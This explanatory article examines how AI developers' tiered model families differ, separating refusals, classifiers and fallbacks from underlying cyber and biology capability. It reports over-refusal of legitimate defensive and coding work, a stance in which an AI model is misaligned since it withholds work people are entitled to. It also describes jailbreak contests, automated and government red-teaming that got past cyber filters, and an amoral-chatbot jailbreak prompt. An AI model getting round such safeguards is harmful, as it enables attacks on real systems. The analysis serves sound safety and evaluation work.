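# Safeguards and underlying capability in tiered AI model families

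## What it means for one version of a model to do less than another

A tiered model family is a group of versions of one AI model that a single developer offers under different names, prices, safeguards or access rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such families. Their versions differ most in cybersecurity and biology, where much of the work is dual use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. For example, a program that breaks into a faulty server can help the owner confirm the fault or help a thief get in. A version that does less than another in these fields may lack the skill, may have learned in training to decline, or may have a filter that blocks the work. The result often looks much the same to the user, because in each case the task is not done.

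### The GPT-5.5 example

OpenAI's post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) compares three access tiers. An access tier is a level of permission, tied to a verified user or organisation, that determines which version or safeguards apply. The default GPT-5.5 is for general use. Security staff vetted by OpenAI can use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which the company recommends for most defensive work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

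The first request was for a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attacker could exploit CVE-2025-55182, a critical and already public flaw in the web software React Server Components. Default GPT-5.5 declined. The trusted-access version complied and included documentation and a deliberately vulnerable server for testing. The next request was to run the exploit on a live target. The trusted-access version declined and offered to help check which of the user's own systems were exposed, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. However, its reported success came from a local test service, so the example shows a willingness to attack a live target but a working attack only on a test machine. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* also describes the demonstration as an attack on a test server.

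These are single answers that OpenAI selected, and it did not show all three tiers on both requests. They still illustrate the difference between permissiveness and underlying capability. Permissiveness is the share of a given set of requests that a version attempts instead of declining or being stopped. Underlying capability is what a model can do when it attempts a task and nothing blocks it, given stated tools and a stated computing budget. According to OpenAI, the Cyber preview is "primarily trained to be more permissive" and is not meant to add much capability beyond GPT-5.5. The answers fit that account, but they would fit equally well if GPT-5.5-Cyber were also better at attacking live systems, because the trusted-access version did not attempt that task.

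### What can produce such a gap

One version of a model may do less than another because of a system-level safeguard, a check outside the model that can block, reroute or flag a request or an answer. A classifier, which is a separate AI system that sorts requests or answers by risk, usually triggers the check. Some developers use a fallback, which hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. If a safeguard is the only cause of the gap between two versions, removing it closes the gap immediately, because the underlying model could already do the work. In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable made no progress on offensive cyber tasks in a setting where classifiers blocked its answers outright, so that result measures the classifiers rather than the underlying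 model's capability.

A trained refusal comes from the model itself, so it remains when every outside filter is removed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose successor to GPT-5.5, completed 1.5% of an internal set of advanced cyber requests with system-level guardrails and 2.0% without them. On that set, the filters accounted for almost none of the gap between Sol and a fully compliant model. Getting past a trained refusal requires finding a different prompt or training the model again.

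Further training can also add skill. A specialised variant, such as one of OpenAI's Cyber models, is a version that a developer has trained further for one field. If that training taught the variant something new, a general version with its filters off will attempt the same task but fail more often. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score, across many similar questions and prompt wordings, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering (direct intervention in the model's internal workings) can bring it out, and *absent* if it needs explicit training. Retraining a model to refuse less releases latent capability, while teaching it new methods of attack adds capability that was absent. One training run can do both, as OpenAI says was the case for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

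The versions may also be different models, meaning that they have different weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Two products with the same weights are the same model, even if their filters differ. A smaller or older model has different weights and often less general ability, so without its filters it would attempt the requests it had refused but fail at those beyond its ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8, the model that takes over Fable's flagged requests, as lacking the reasoning ability to complete them. Different weights do not prove a difference in ability, though, because retraining a model only to refuse less also changes its weights.

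Versions of a model with the same weights are guaranteed to perform equally only under the same conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it uses more parallel computing power on each answer. Limits on the number of steps also matter. When OpenAI ran ExploitBench, a test of turning a browser-engine flaw into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber when each had 300 turns, but the difference shrank at 600. Matching the tools and budget narrows or closes this kind of gap, while removing a filter does not affect it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full capability through prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training. A test with too little elicitation will underestimate what the model can do.

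These causes can combine, and probably do in the GPT-5.5 example. OpenAI showed the default version's refusal in two forms. In one, a notice told the user that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk. In the other, the model itself declined to write the exploit and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions. OpenAI attributes the change under Trusted Access to fewer refusals by classifiers, which explains why the notice disappeared but not why the model itself stopped refusing. OpenAI gave no mechanism for that second change. The difference between Trusted Access and GPT-5.5-Cyber has another cause, since OpenAI says it trained the Cyber version to be more permissive.

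For the same reason, "safeguards off" needs explaining wherever it appears. It means that an evaluation ran either with the classifiers disabled or on a version of the model trained not to refuse. The two set-ups can give very different results on the same model, as the 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 lists the model's safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual actors and trust-based access as separate cyber safeguards, so disabling the monitor leaves the safety training in place.

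### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Researchers ran into this confusion well before developers sold models in cyber tiers. In the spring and summer of 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, thought it had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied making it worse. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right.

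The three researchers put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered through its API. The first version of the paper covered mathematics, sensitive questions, code and visual puzzles. An October revision expanded these four tasks to eight, adding tasks such as an opinion survey, a medical exam and a search agent.

The most widely reported result came from 500 questions asking whether a given number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-4 also answered fewer questions, with its response rate falling from 21% to 5% on 100 sensitive questions and from 97.6% to 22.1% on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. Both models gained about two percentage points on the visual puzzles.

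Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their central point was that capability and behaviour are different. A chatbot acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and costly first stage, which developers do not repeat for a given model. They do regularly repeat fine-tuning, the cheaper stage that follows, which shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress capabilities. One should therefore expect behaviour to vary a good deal between March and June while capability stays much the same.

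All 500 numbers in the mathematics task were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had shifted in the opposite direction. They argued that all four snapshots were equally poor at the task and differed only in their default guess. They also objected that Chen and colleagues had checked whether the output of the programming task would run unedited, but not whether the code was correct. The June GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running.

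The October revision supports the second objection. When Chen and colleagues removed the text surrounding the code, the share of GPT-4 programs that passed the tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. GPT-4's code had improved, although its programming appeared much worse when its responses were tested as delivered.

The prime-number results are harder to interpret. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy on a mixture of primes and composites still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If the mixture was even, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, close to the June version's score but well below the March version's. The choice of numbers may explain part of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had excluded composites with small factors, the easiest ones to spot. Even so, the fall does not establish that the model lost an ability, because a model that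 skips the working will get such questions wrong even if it could have done the working. The June version had largely stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, and its average answer on the original prime questions shrank from 821 characters to about four. In a related task, counting happy numbers, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy by 56.6 percentage points and the June version's by only 3.2.

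Two further results from the same paper show that a model's score can fall well below its ability. Chen and colleagues repeated the sensitive questions with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, in this case an instruction to play an amoral chatbot. The March GPT-4 answered 78% of them directly, against 21% when asked plainly, so it could evidently produce most of those answers and had been declining to. The researchers thought it likely that OpenAI had added a stronger "safety layer" by June, but from outside they could not tell whether that meant a filter or new training. The other result comes from the search agent test, on which GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March and 37.8% in June. In one example in the paper, the March version had found the right answer but gave it in a format that the surrounding software could not read.

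Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in slides from October of that year, summarised the critics' conclusion as no evidence that capability had degraded, though slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it. This leaves open the possibility that some ability did decline. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

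The view that pre-training supplies capability and later training shapes only behaviour was reasonable in 2023 but is now dated. OpenAI says it uses later training to make its Cyber models better at finding and exploiting flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports the company's claim that the November 2026 model beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". Capability and behaviour are still distinct, but the stage of training at which a change occurred no longer shows which of them changed.

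### Who needs the distinction

When one version of a model does less than another, the customer's remedy depends on whether the model refuses the task or is unable to do it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders meet high refusal rates across the leading models. These customers gain little from a more capable model with the same restrictions, but may gain a great deal from applying for a different access tier. If the model attempts the task and fails, a new tier with the same weights will not help.

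Fallbacks make the diagnosis harder because the customer still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page of developer documentation, warns that its systems may mistakenly reroute legitimate security work to the older GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber to OpenAI's coding tool wrote that a session suddenly became slower and had a "very different feeling". According to the logs, GPT-5.2 was answering in place of the newer model. This is one anecdote, and the subscriber only guessed at the reason, but it is consistent with *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to that thread, rerouted users could verify themselves to regain the model, and OpenAI still planned to add notices.

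Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in AI as Normal Technology in 2023 that it is little comfort to frustrated users to hear that a capability still exists but now needs a new prompt, and that software built on the model may break. Willison (2023), a software developer, complained at the time that nobody could build dependable products on a platform that changed in undocumented ways. Behaviour can also change while the product name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was run twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the runs.

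People who assess a model's risk have to consider what it could do without its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, "with the right tools and access". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version still refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. An assessor who tried only that version could badly underrate what a user might do after a successful jailbreak, or what a thief might do with the weights. An assessor could also make the opposite mistake and assume that a permissive model is a powerful one, but a weak model that refuses nothing may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses a great deal.

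A benchmark may count both refused and failed tasks as zero, in which case a low score reveals little about which occurred. Some tests also leave out part of the product. For example, OpenAI's estimates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 measured the model's own behaviour without the other safety layers that customers encounter. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a noisy aggregate over dissimilar items, and a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer can cause the failure. To compare two versions, a reader needs to know which safeguards were active, what tools and budget each version had, and how many tasks each one attempted.

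## One model behind two sets of filters

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went at first only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the pair, both have the same weights, and Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If that account is right, nearly every difference between the two products comes from the safeguards.

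### The path of a request

Fable runs several classifiers on each request. The one for cybersecurity works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it processes text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cyber exchanges. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

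Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many actions, because it sees them as the route to widespread abuse.

Anthropic's launch post names three fields that trigger a fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The cybersecurity filter covers writing exploits and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network. Much of this work is dual use, so defenders testing their own company's systems will also set off the filter.

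When Fable launched, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and showed the user which model had answered. The API instead blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason with a category. The developer can then retry, call another model or opt in to an automatic fallback on Anthropic's side.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. An attached document can therefore trigger a switch even if the user's question is harmless. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back, which may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged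 request pauses the conversation instead.

### Lifting the filters one field at a time

Because each field has its own classifier, Anthropic can lift the safeguards in one field and leave the others running. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biomedical researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still in place. The launch post calls this version both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two descriptions are equivalent because the weights are identical. But a biologist and a security engineer might both have "Mythos 5" and each be refused help with the other's work, so the product name is a poor guide to what a particular customer can do.

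Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successor pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair says that the Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted users, and that the Cyber Verification Program would do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future". It also says that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, whereas vetted customers still have some, though more permissive ones. Mythos 5.1's test scores may therefore be higher than some approved users can reach.

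Customers can also benefit from the less restricted version without direct access to it. Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. The product itself limits what users can ask for.

### How often the filter steps in

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. Given that timing, the figure is probably based on use before the general release. It also counts sessions rather than requests or people, so a few biologists could be triggering the filter throughout the day even if most users never do.

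Anthropic's own tests produced much higher rates when the work was closer to the filtered fields, as the table shows.

| Setting | Unit counted | Share flagged or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| General use, early data | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding tasks in a command line | Trials | 20.9% |
| Simulated users trying to elicit misuse | Conversation transcripts | Over half |
| ExploitBench, building browser exploits | Episodes | 407 of 410 |

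The Terminal-Bench result is the most useful of these for an ordinary software developer. The benchmark tests practical coding, not attacks, but about one in five trials triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8.

The refusal rate on harmless requests, a common measure of excessive caution, can miss this drawback. Anthropic tested Fable through the API on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, with the classifiers and model switching active, and recorded a refusal rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.03% for Mythos. The test counted requests that the model declined to engage with, so a harmless request that Opus 4.8 answered instead would apparently not count as a refusal, even though the user did not get the model they had chosen.

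### What a score of zero measures

Fable made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests when its classifiers blocked answers outright. This result reflects the filter, since both a model with no hacking ability and one much stronger than Mythos would have scored zero behind the same classifiers.

The results for Mythos 5 show how much ability the zero hid. Anthropic gave each model a set of known crashes in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn one into a working exploit. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points and Opus 4.8 5.56.

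The same weights can therefore produce three quite different cyber scores. Without filters, the score is Mythos's, and with blocking it is zero. With fallback, it should be close to Opus 4.8's, because Opus completes the tasks. Anthropic says Fable's cyber performance is nearly identical to Opus's, but it infers this from how consistently the classifiers fire and publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable with fallback.

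The inference is reasonable, but on ExploitBench the filter flagged an episode after 27 turns on average, out of a budget of 300. In a product with fallback, Opus would therefore take over a task that the stronger model had already started. The lack of any progress in the blocking tests suggests that this head start would help Opus little, at least on the tasks Anthropic used.

The zero still shows that the classifiers stopped this kind of work before it made any progress, when nobody was trying to get around them. A filter that blocked every request would have produced the same result, so the zero doesn't indicate how much legitimate work the classifiers also stopped.

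### Benchmark scores that combine two models

Outside the cyber tests, Anthropic's main results table for June counts answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, as Fable's. According to a note under the table, Fable's production safeguards, including this fallback, are why some of its scores are slightly lower than those of Mythos. The two models score almost the same on tests that seldom trigger the filter. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer.

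On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the gap was wider, with Mythos 5 at 88.0%, Fable 5 at 84.3% and Opus 4.8 at 82.7%. If the 20.9% of trials that fell back to Opus had been a random sample, and Opus had done as well on them as on the whole test, Fable should have scored about 86.9% (79.1% of 88.0 plus 20.9% of 82.7). Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, Opus may do worse when it takes over a task partway through, or the difference may be chance. Separate scores for trials with and without a fallback would help show which explanation is right, but Anthropic did not give them.

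Other benchmarks have no Fable score. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program's source code from the compiled program and its documentation. Anthropic reported a range of 84–93% for Mythos and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, but nothing for Fable, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. The biology results in the main table also cover Mythos but not Fable. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a set of biological data problems that human experts had not solved, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. At launch, a Fable customer with such a problem would most likely have got an answer from Opus. Readers of the table therefore have to check whether a score is for Mythos or Fable before applying it to the product on sale.

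The same question arises with independent rankings. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists one entry as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". "Max" is the effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before answering. "With fallback" most naturally means that another model answered whatever Opus 5.5's safeguards flagged, and that those answers counted towards the score. The score would then measure what a customer receives with fallback on, rather than the performance of Opus 5.5 alone. The second model's name and its share of the answers aren't given in the label. Its effect on the score would be small if few questions were flagged, but could be large on a test with a lot of cybersecurity or biology.

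Evaluators can handle a flagged question in at least three ways: they can accept the fallback answer, score the block as a failure, or run the benchmark with the safeguards off. This choice alone can make two published scores for the same model differ.

### Whether users were told

In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Opus 4.8. The system card described a fourth safeguard that the post did not list, covering a narrow range of work on building frontier AI models, such as systems for training a model across many machines. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards, and its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

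At launch, this fourth safeguard did not switch models or show a notice, so users working on the affected tasks would still have seen Fable's name on the answer. Anthropic later described it as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning it changed what the model could do while it was running. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, causing apparent distress that Anthropic says it corrected before launch.

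Anthropic reversed the decision within days. Its developer account announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it to find its limits, whereas the company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives. It called the decision to use an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June the system card described the visible version.

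The launch promise was therefore narrower than it might have seemed, because it covered fallbacks in three fields and the hidden safeguard was not a fallback. That safeguard was also harder to detect than any of the others, since a weakened answer looks like the model's best attempt. An engineer who compared Fable with another model on a task where it applied could easily have concluded that Fable lacked the skill.

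Accounts of distillation are less consistent. The announcement quoted by thezvi compared the new notice only with those for cybersecurity and biology, and did not mention distillation. But the launch post lists distillation among the fields where users are notified of a fallback, and Anthropic's current help page lists it, along with frontier AI development, among the checks meant to switch models visibly. The documents describe no hidden measure against distillation, though an outsider would find it hard to rule one out.

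A notice also reaches only people using Anthropic's interface. With automatic fallback through the API, the switch appears in the data returned to the developer, and users of the developer's product will learn of it only if the developer tells them.

### Changes since launch

Anthropic suspended access to both models in June and later restored it. The largest change to the filters since then has been in biology. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use the model for other work before a more precise classifier was ready. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for that classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

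For its August 2026 update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, fallbacks related to biology fell by about 85%. Users should now get Fable's own answers to most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Anthropic does not consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development.

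The 85% figure is relative, and Anthropic did not publish the rates before and after the update. It said the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate for that either. Even so, the update clearly shows permissiveness changing while capability stayed the same. Anthropic described no change to the model, yet a Fable user could get help in August that the product had withheld in June.

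Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Claude Opus 5 already did. It is still meant to block the other dual-use cyber work that Fable 5 blocked. Because Fable 5.1 is better at cyber tasks, Anthropic widened the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

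These two statements can both be true because in September Anthropic defined false positives as blocks of uses that the classifier was not intended to block. The company accepted that the wider margin would include some harmless requests, so blocking those was intended and did not count as a false positive. In the August post on biology, by contrast, it had called such requests false positives. A fall in the September measure therefore does not establish that harmless cyber requests now get through more often overall.

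As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer begins. It explains that false positives are lowest in those categories, which do not include cybersecurity. The help page also warns users to expect high fallback rates on cyber tasks, even though Fable can help with routine ones.

The fallback model now also depends on the field. Flagged biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive cyber techniques still go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own fallbacks, so the design now extends beyond the two models Anthropic introduced it for.

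### When the filter fails

If a harmful request gets past Fable's filter, the answer comes from the same model that Mythos users have. Fable therefore lacks the protection of a weaker public model, which would limit the damage from a failed filter. The model's trained refusals remain, but Mythos 5 has them too and still completed most of the Firefox exploit trials. Anthropic also judges that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups working on chemical or biological weapons.

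The case for releasing Fable therefore depends heavily on the strength of the classifiers. To test them, Anthropic chose cyber tasks that the earlier Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards instead of a lack of skill. An automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its default safeguards. It got Fable to complete 5%.

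People have also tried to defeat the filters for money. A public contest on Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable's, drew about 100,000 attempts. Two succeeded on individual tasks, but none produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. A private contest on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants in both contests lacked API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, which made their job harder than a real attacker's might be.

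The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made more progress. Its testers got the model to answer single harmful cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a complete one. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released Fable. Anthropic does not claim the filters are perfect, but it expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

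Anthropic also keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many separate requests. These safeguards do not help against someone who steals the weights, because the classifiers are not part of them. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the unfiltered biological capabilities, though in June the company did not believe such states were making this a priority.

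## Versions retrained to refuse less

Anthropic's Mythos 5 is more permissive than Fable 5 because it has fewer filters around the same weights. OpenAI's Cyber models also have different weights from its general models, because the company has trained them further on security work. A customer who switches from a general model to a Cyber model may find that it accepts more requests, does the work better, or both. OpenAI's published figures do not always separate these effects.

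### How further training changes willingness and skill

To reduce refusals alone, a developer can collect requests that the model declines, pair them with answers that comply, and train the model on these pairs until it tends to comply. The answers need only contain what the model could already have written. To add skill, a developer can give the model practice problems whose results a computer can check, such as reading a secret file on a vulnerable server, which requires a working exploit. Training then reinforces whatever the model did on its successful attempts.

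Training for skill and training for compliance tend to have overlapping effects. A model that refuses a practice problem earns no reward, so training for skill also discourages refusals on similar problems. Answers written to teach compliance may include techniques that the model did not know. OpenAI's August 2026 post on GPT-5.6-Cyber gives the aims of the training but not the data or the method, so outsiders have to infer from test results how much of each the training involved.

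The most useful figure for telling whether retraining changed skill or only willingness is the conditional success rate, the share of attempted tasks that a version completes correctly. If only willingness changed, the general model and its Cyber version should have about the same rate on the tasks that both attempt, given equal tools and computing budgets. If the Cyber version does better on those tasks, it has probably gained skill. The comparison must use the same tasks for both because a permissive version also attempts tasks that the general model refuses. If those tasks are harder, the permissive version's average can fall without any loss of ability.

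### The early Cyber models

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026. TechRadar's *'Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense'* summarises the changes from GPT-5.4 as reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code) and "lower refusal boundaries". The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that only users approved for the highest tier of Trusted Access for Cyber could use it.

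Reverse engineering, which sounds like a new skill in that summary, may have been largely something the model was newly allowed to do. A month later, OpenAI listed it among the tasks that vetted defenders could do with the ordinary GPT-5.5, because its classifiers refused them less often. The general model could evidently do reverse engineering, at least by that generation.

OpenAI was more explicit about GPT-5.5-Cyber, the May 2026 preview that it had trained mainly to be permissive. It did not expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation, and reserved it for work that still ran into refusals under Trusted Access, such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. That division makes sense if the two models are about equally skilled, because a defender whose requests GPT-5.5 already accepts would then gain little by switching.

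### What the completion rate counts

In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and reorganised its access programme under the name Daybreak. Approved customers on the Daybreak Blue tier use general models such as Sol without the system-level cyber safeguards, while those on Daybreak Red use the Cyber models.

OpenAI also created a test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to measure how much less often the new model refuses. It covers requests for exploit chains (attacks that combine several flaws), ways around a login, privilege escalation (gaining more control of a system than an account should have) and other advanced work.

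| Version | Safeguards and training | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model, all safeguards on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Same model, system-level safeguards removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Earlier model, retrained mainly to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Sol retrained to refuse less and to gain skill | 95.0% |

Sol's two rates differ by half a point, so its trained refusals are the obvious reason for its low score. OpenAI says that Sol refuses some highly dual-use requests, such as penetration testing of live systems, even without system-level guardrails. Retraining the same base model raised the rate by 93 points.

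Sol's filters have little left to block in this test because it consists of advanced requests of the kind that Sol itself tends to refuse. The filters may have more effect on other work. OpenAI says that they can block legitimate defensive work and that removing them helps with tasks such as investigating a break-in. OpenAI designed the test to measure the drop in refusals and did not publish the full set of requests. On a security team's ordinary work, Sol would probably complete a much larger share of requests, and the Cyber models would have a smaller lead.

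GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of these requests, even though OpenAI had trained it mainly to be permissive. Security researchers had also complained about its persistent refusals. A "permissive" model can therefore still refuse many requests, and whether customers notice depends on the work they do.

One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a macOS tool to bypass the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypt cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol, both with its safeguards on and with Daybreak Blue. Stolen cookies can give an attacker access to someone's accounts, so the request is close to credential theft. OpenAI had said in May that it would continue to block credential theft for defenders with Trusted Access.

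The published extract from GPT-5.6-Cyber's reply shows that the model attempted the task, but not whether the tool worked. The overall completion rate likewise measures permissiveness rather than the share of attacks that succeed. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6-Cyber "completes" 95.0% of the requests, but defines the test as measuring how often models "will respond" to them. By that definition, a fluent answer containing a broken exploit would count as a completion.

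The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* similarly describes the main change as one of compliance, not raw intelligence, which is a fair reading of the completion rate. The article also says that the same underlying model now answers where it used to decline. That is only loosely true, because OpenAI changed Sol's weights to make GPT-5.6-Cyber and says it also trained the model for skill. Axios likewise called it a "more cyber-permissive version" of Sol, which leaves out the skill training.

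### Whether GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at the work

OpenAI said it had tried to improve two skills: finding previously unknown flaws and developing exploit chains. In its August post, it compared the new model with Sol on four capability tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs the attacker's code | GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
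| Unknown-flaw evaluation | Find new flaws in current open-source software, prove their impact and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol |
| Vulnerability discovery and report writing | Find flaws in a code base, demonstrate them and write a report | Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, and both beat GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| ExploitBench | Develop a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit | Sol did best with 300 turns, and the gap narrowed with 600 |

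Sol's two wins are the easiest results to interpret, because a model cannot win by refusing. With Daybreak Blue access, Sol was the best of the models at building browser exploits, yet it completed only 2.0% of the requests in the completion-rate test, some of which also concerned exploit development. Sol's refusals must therefore depend on how a task is presented. A benchmark supplies a defined flaw and an isolated environment, which a bare request for a tool that breaks into someone's password store lacks. The 2.0% figure would be a very poor guide to how often Sol attempts exploit tasks in a laboratory.

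GPT-5.6-Cyber's two wins are more ambiguous. Added skill from the training would explain both, and OpenAI credits "specialized training" for the result on unknown flaws. However, the instructions in that evaluation call for exploits with the greatest possible impact, which could make Sol decline. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model refused, so some of the advantage could come from GPT-5.6-Cyber refusing less often.

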